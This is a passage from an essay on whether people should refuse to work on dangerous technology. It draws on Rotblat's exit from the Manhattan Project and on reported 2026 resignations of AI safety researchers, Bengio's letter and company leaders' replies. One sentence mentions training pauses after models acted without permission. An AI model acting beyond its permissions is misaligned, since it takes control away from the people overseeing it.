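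George's case is more help to Ben. If Ben works in Ana's laboratory, he may refuse to take part even if his replacement would be less careful. He does not have to prove that leaving will make people safer, because he is deciding only what to do with his own life.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat accepted the argument about a rival and later found that it no longer applied. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in his own colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit his decision to confide in them with setting off Britain's bomb project.

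Rotblat then joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its attempt. By then he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb to attack. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the following year the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which they had never feared as a rival in building the bomb.

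His fear was reasonable in 1939, because physicists in Germany knew about fission and a German bomb would have been a disaster. But his reason for working on the bomb depended on the chance that Germany would build one, and that chance changed. In Ana's case, if the rival's chance of building fell from 90% to 10%, the risk from stopping would fall from 13.5% to 1.5%, and her reason for going ahead would be gone. By then she would have staff, investors and a nearly finished system, which would make it harder to stop. She should say at the start what evidence about her rivals would make her stop, and ask someone outside the company to keep checking for it.

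When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, his work stayed behind. Someone who builds a dangerous technology to keep it from one rival does not control who will use it later or for what purpose.

### Should safety-minded staff leave AI companies?

Employees of AI companies argued publicly about the same choice in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race anyway because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Coxon gave up company shares that would have started vesting two months later, as Antonin (2026) notes in *Good people refuse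 to do bad things*.

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and he did not think private companies should make such decisions alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also did not think the race was inevitable. He was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories, and he asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down or call for different conditions (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

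Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. But he stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best. So two well-informed people who largely agreed about the risk made opposite choices.

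Two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Joe Benton publicly explained his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He describes former colleagues who feel trapped: if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton chose to join METR, which tests AI models from outside the companies. Joe Carlsmith had earlier made the opposite choice, announcing in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was moving from a charitable funder to the company to help design Claude's character.

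Bengio's letter, published on 8 October, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He concedes that they have real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejects the argument about rivals because he thinks no company is ready to build such systems safely, and neither is the United States or China. Bengio has an interest in these researchers leaving, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them. But he also has reason to know the temptation he describes, since he admits that he spent years playing down the danger because he loved his work.

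The companies' leaders accepted much of the criticism but not the conclusion. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published his plan to slow down without stopping. In November he still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Short pauses are evidently possible even in a race. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models acted without permission, although OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model in late August.

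Whether someone should leave depends on what they do. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Losing a pretraining researcher may slow the company down a little, but if someone who tests for dangerous behaviour leaves and nobody as good replaces them, the next model may be less safe. George's colleague would therefore have a better case for asking a safety tester to stay than for asking Coxon.

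The colleague's argument also doesn't account for how a resignation can inform the public. Coxon's replacement could do his job, but could not have drawn worldwide attention by leaving it. Later resignations will probably attract less attention. And if the most worried employees all leave, those who remain will be more optimistic on average, so the company may become more confident without learning anything new. A safety researcher who stays should be able to name something that staying has changed, and should decide in advance what would make them leave.

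### What the objector may do

Ben may refuse to work for Ana, invest in her company or sell her computer chips without waiting for a treaty or permission. One refusal will rarely stop a project, but people with the right skills are scarce, so their reluctance makes the project slower and more expensive.

Ben may publish evidence of danger. Antonin compares Coxon with the Facebook employee who, five years earlier, had to decide what to do about the company's research on how it affected young people's body image. Evidence matters even more with AI because, as Benton points out, a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. But Ben should not publish instructions that would help others build the dangerous system. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and printed the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments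 then knew. The magazine did this because its staff thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. The public can judge whether a laboratory has hidden an accident without learning how to repeat the accident.

A researcher who objects to a launch may organise with colleagues. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Organising answers the threat of replacement better than resigning alone, because a company that can replace one researcher would struggle to replace several hundred who had all promised to leave if it launched without independent tests.

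Ben may lobby for laws, but they should bind every builder, because if he stops only Ana and the rival is 90% likely to build, he raises the risk from 10% to 13.5%. Benton wants companies to report dangerous incidents, reveal how fast their systems are improving and submit to independent assessment. Benton also points out that companies could currently be sued under competition law for agreeing to restrain themselves together, so Ben could ask for an exemption for safety agreements. Ben may also sue, as four nonprofits did in November.

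None of this gives Ben a veto. Ana can hire other people, answer his evidence, lobby against him and defend herself in court. If he sabotaged her computers or threatened her staff instead, he would be deciding the matter for everyone on the basis of his 30%, though he may be wrong, and he would leave the rival in the lead.
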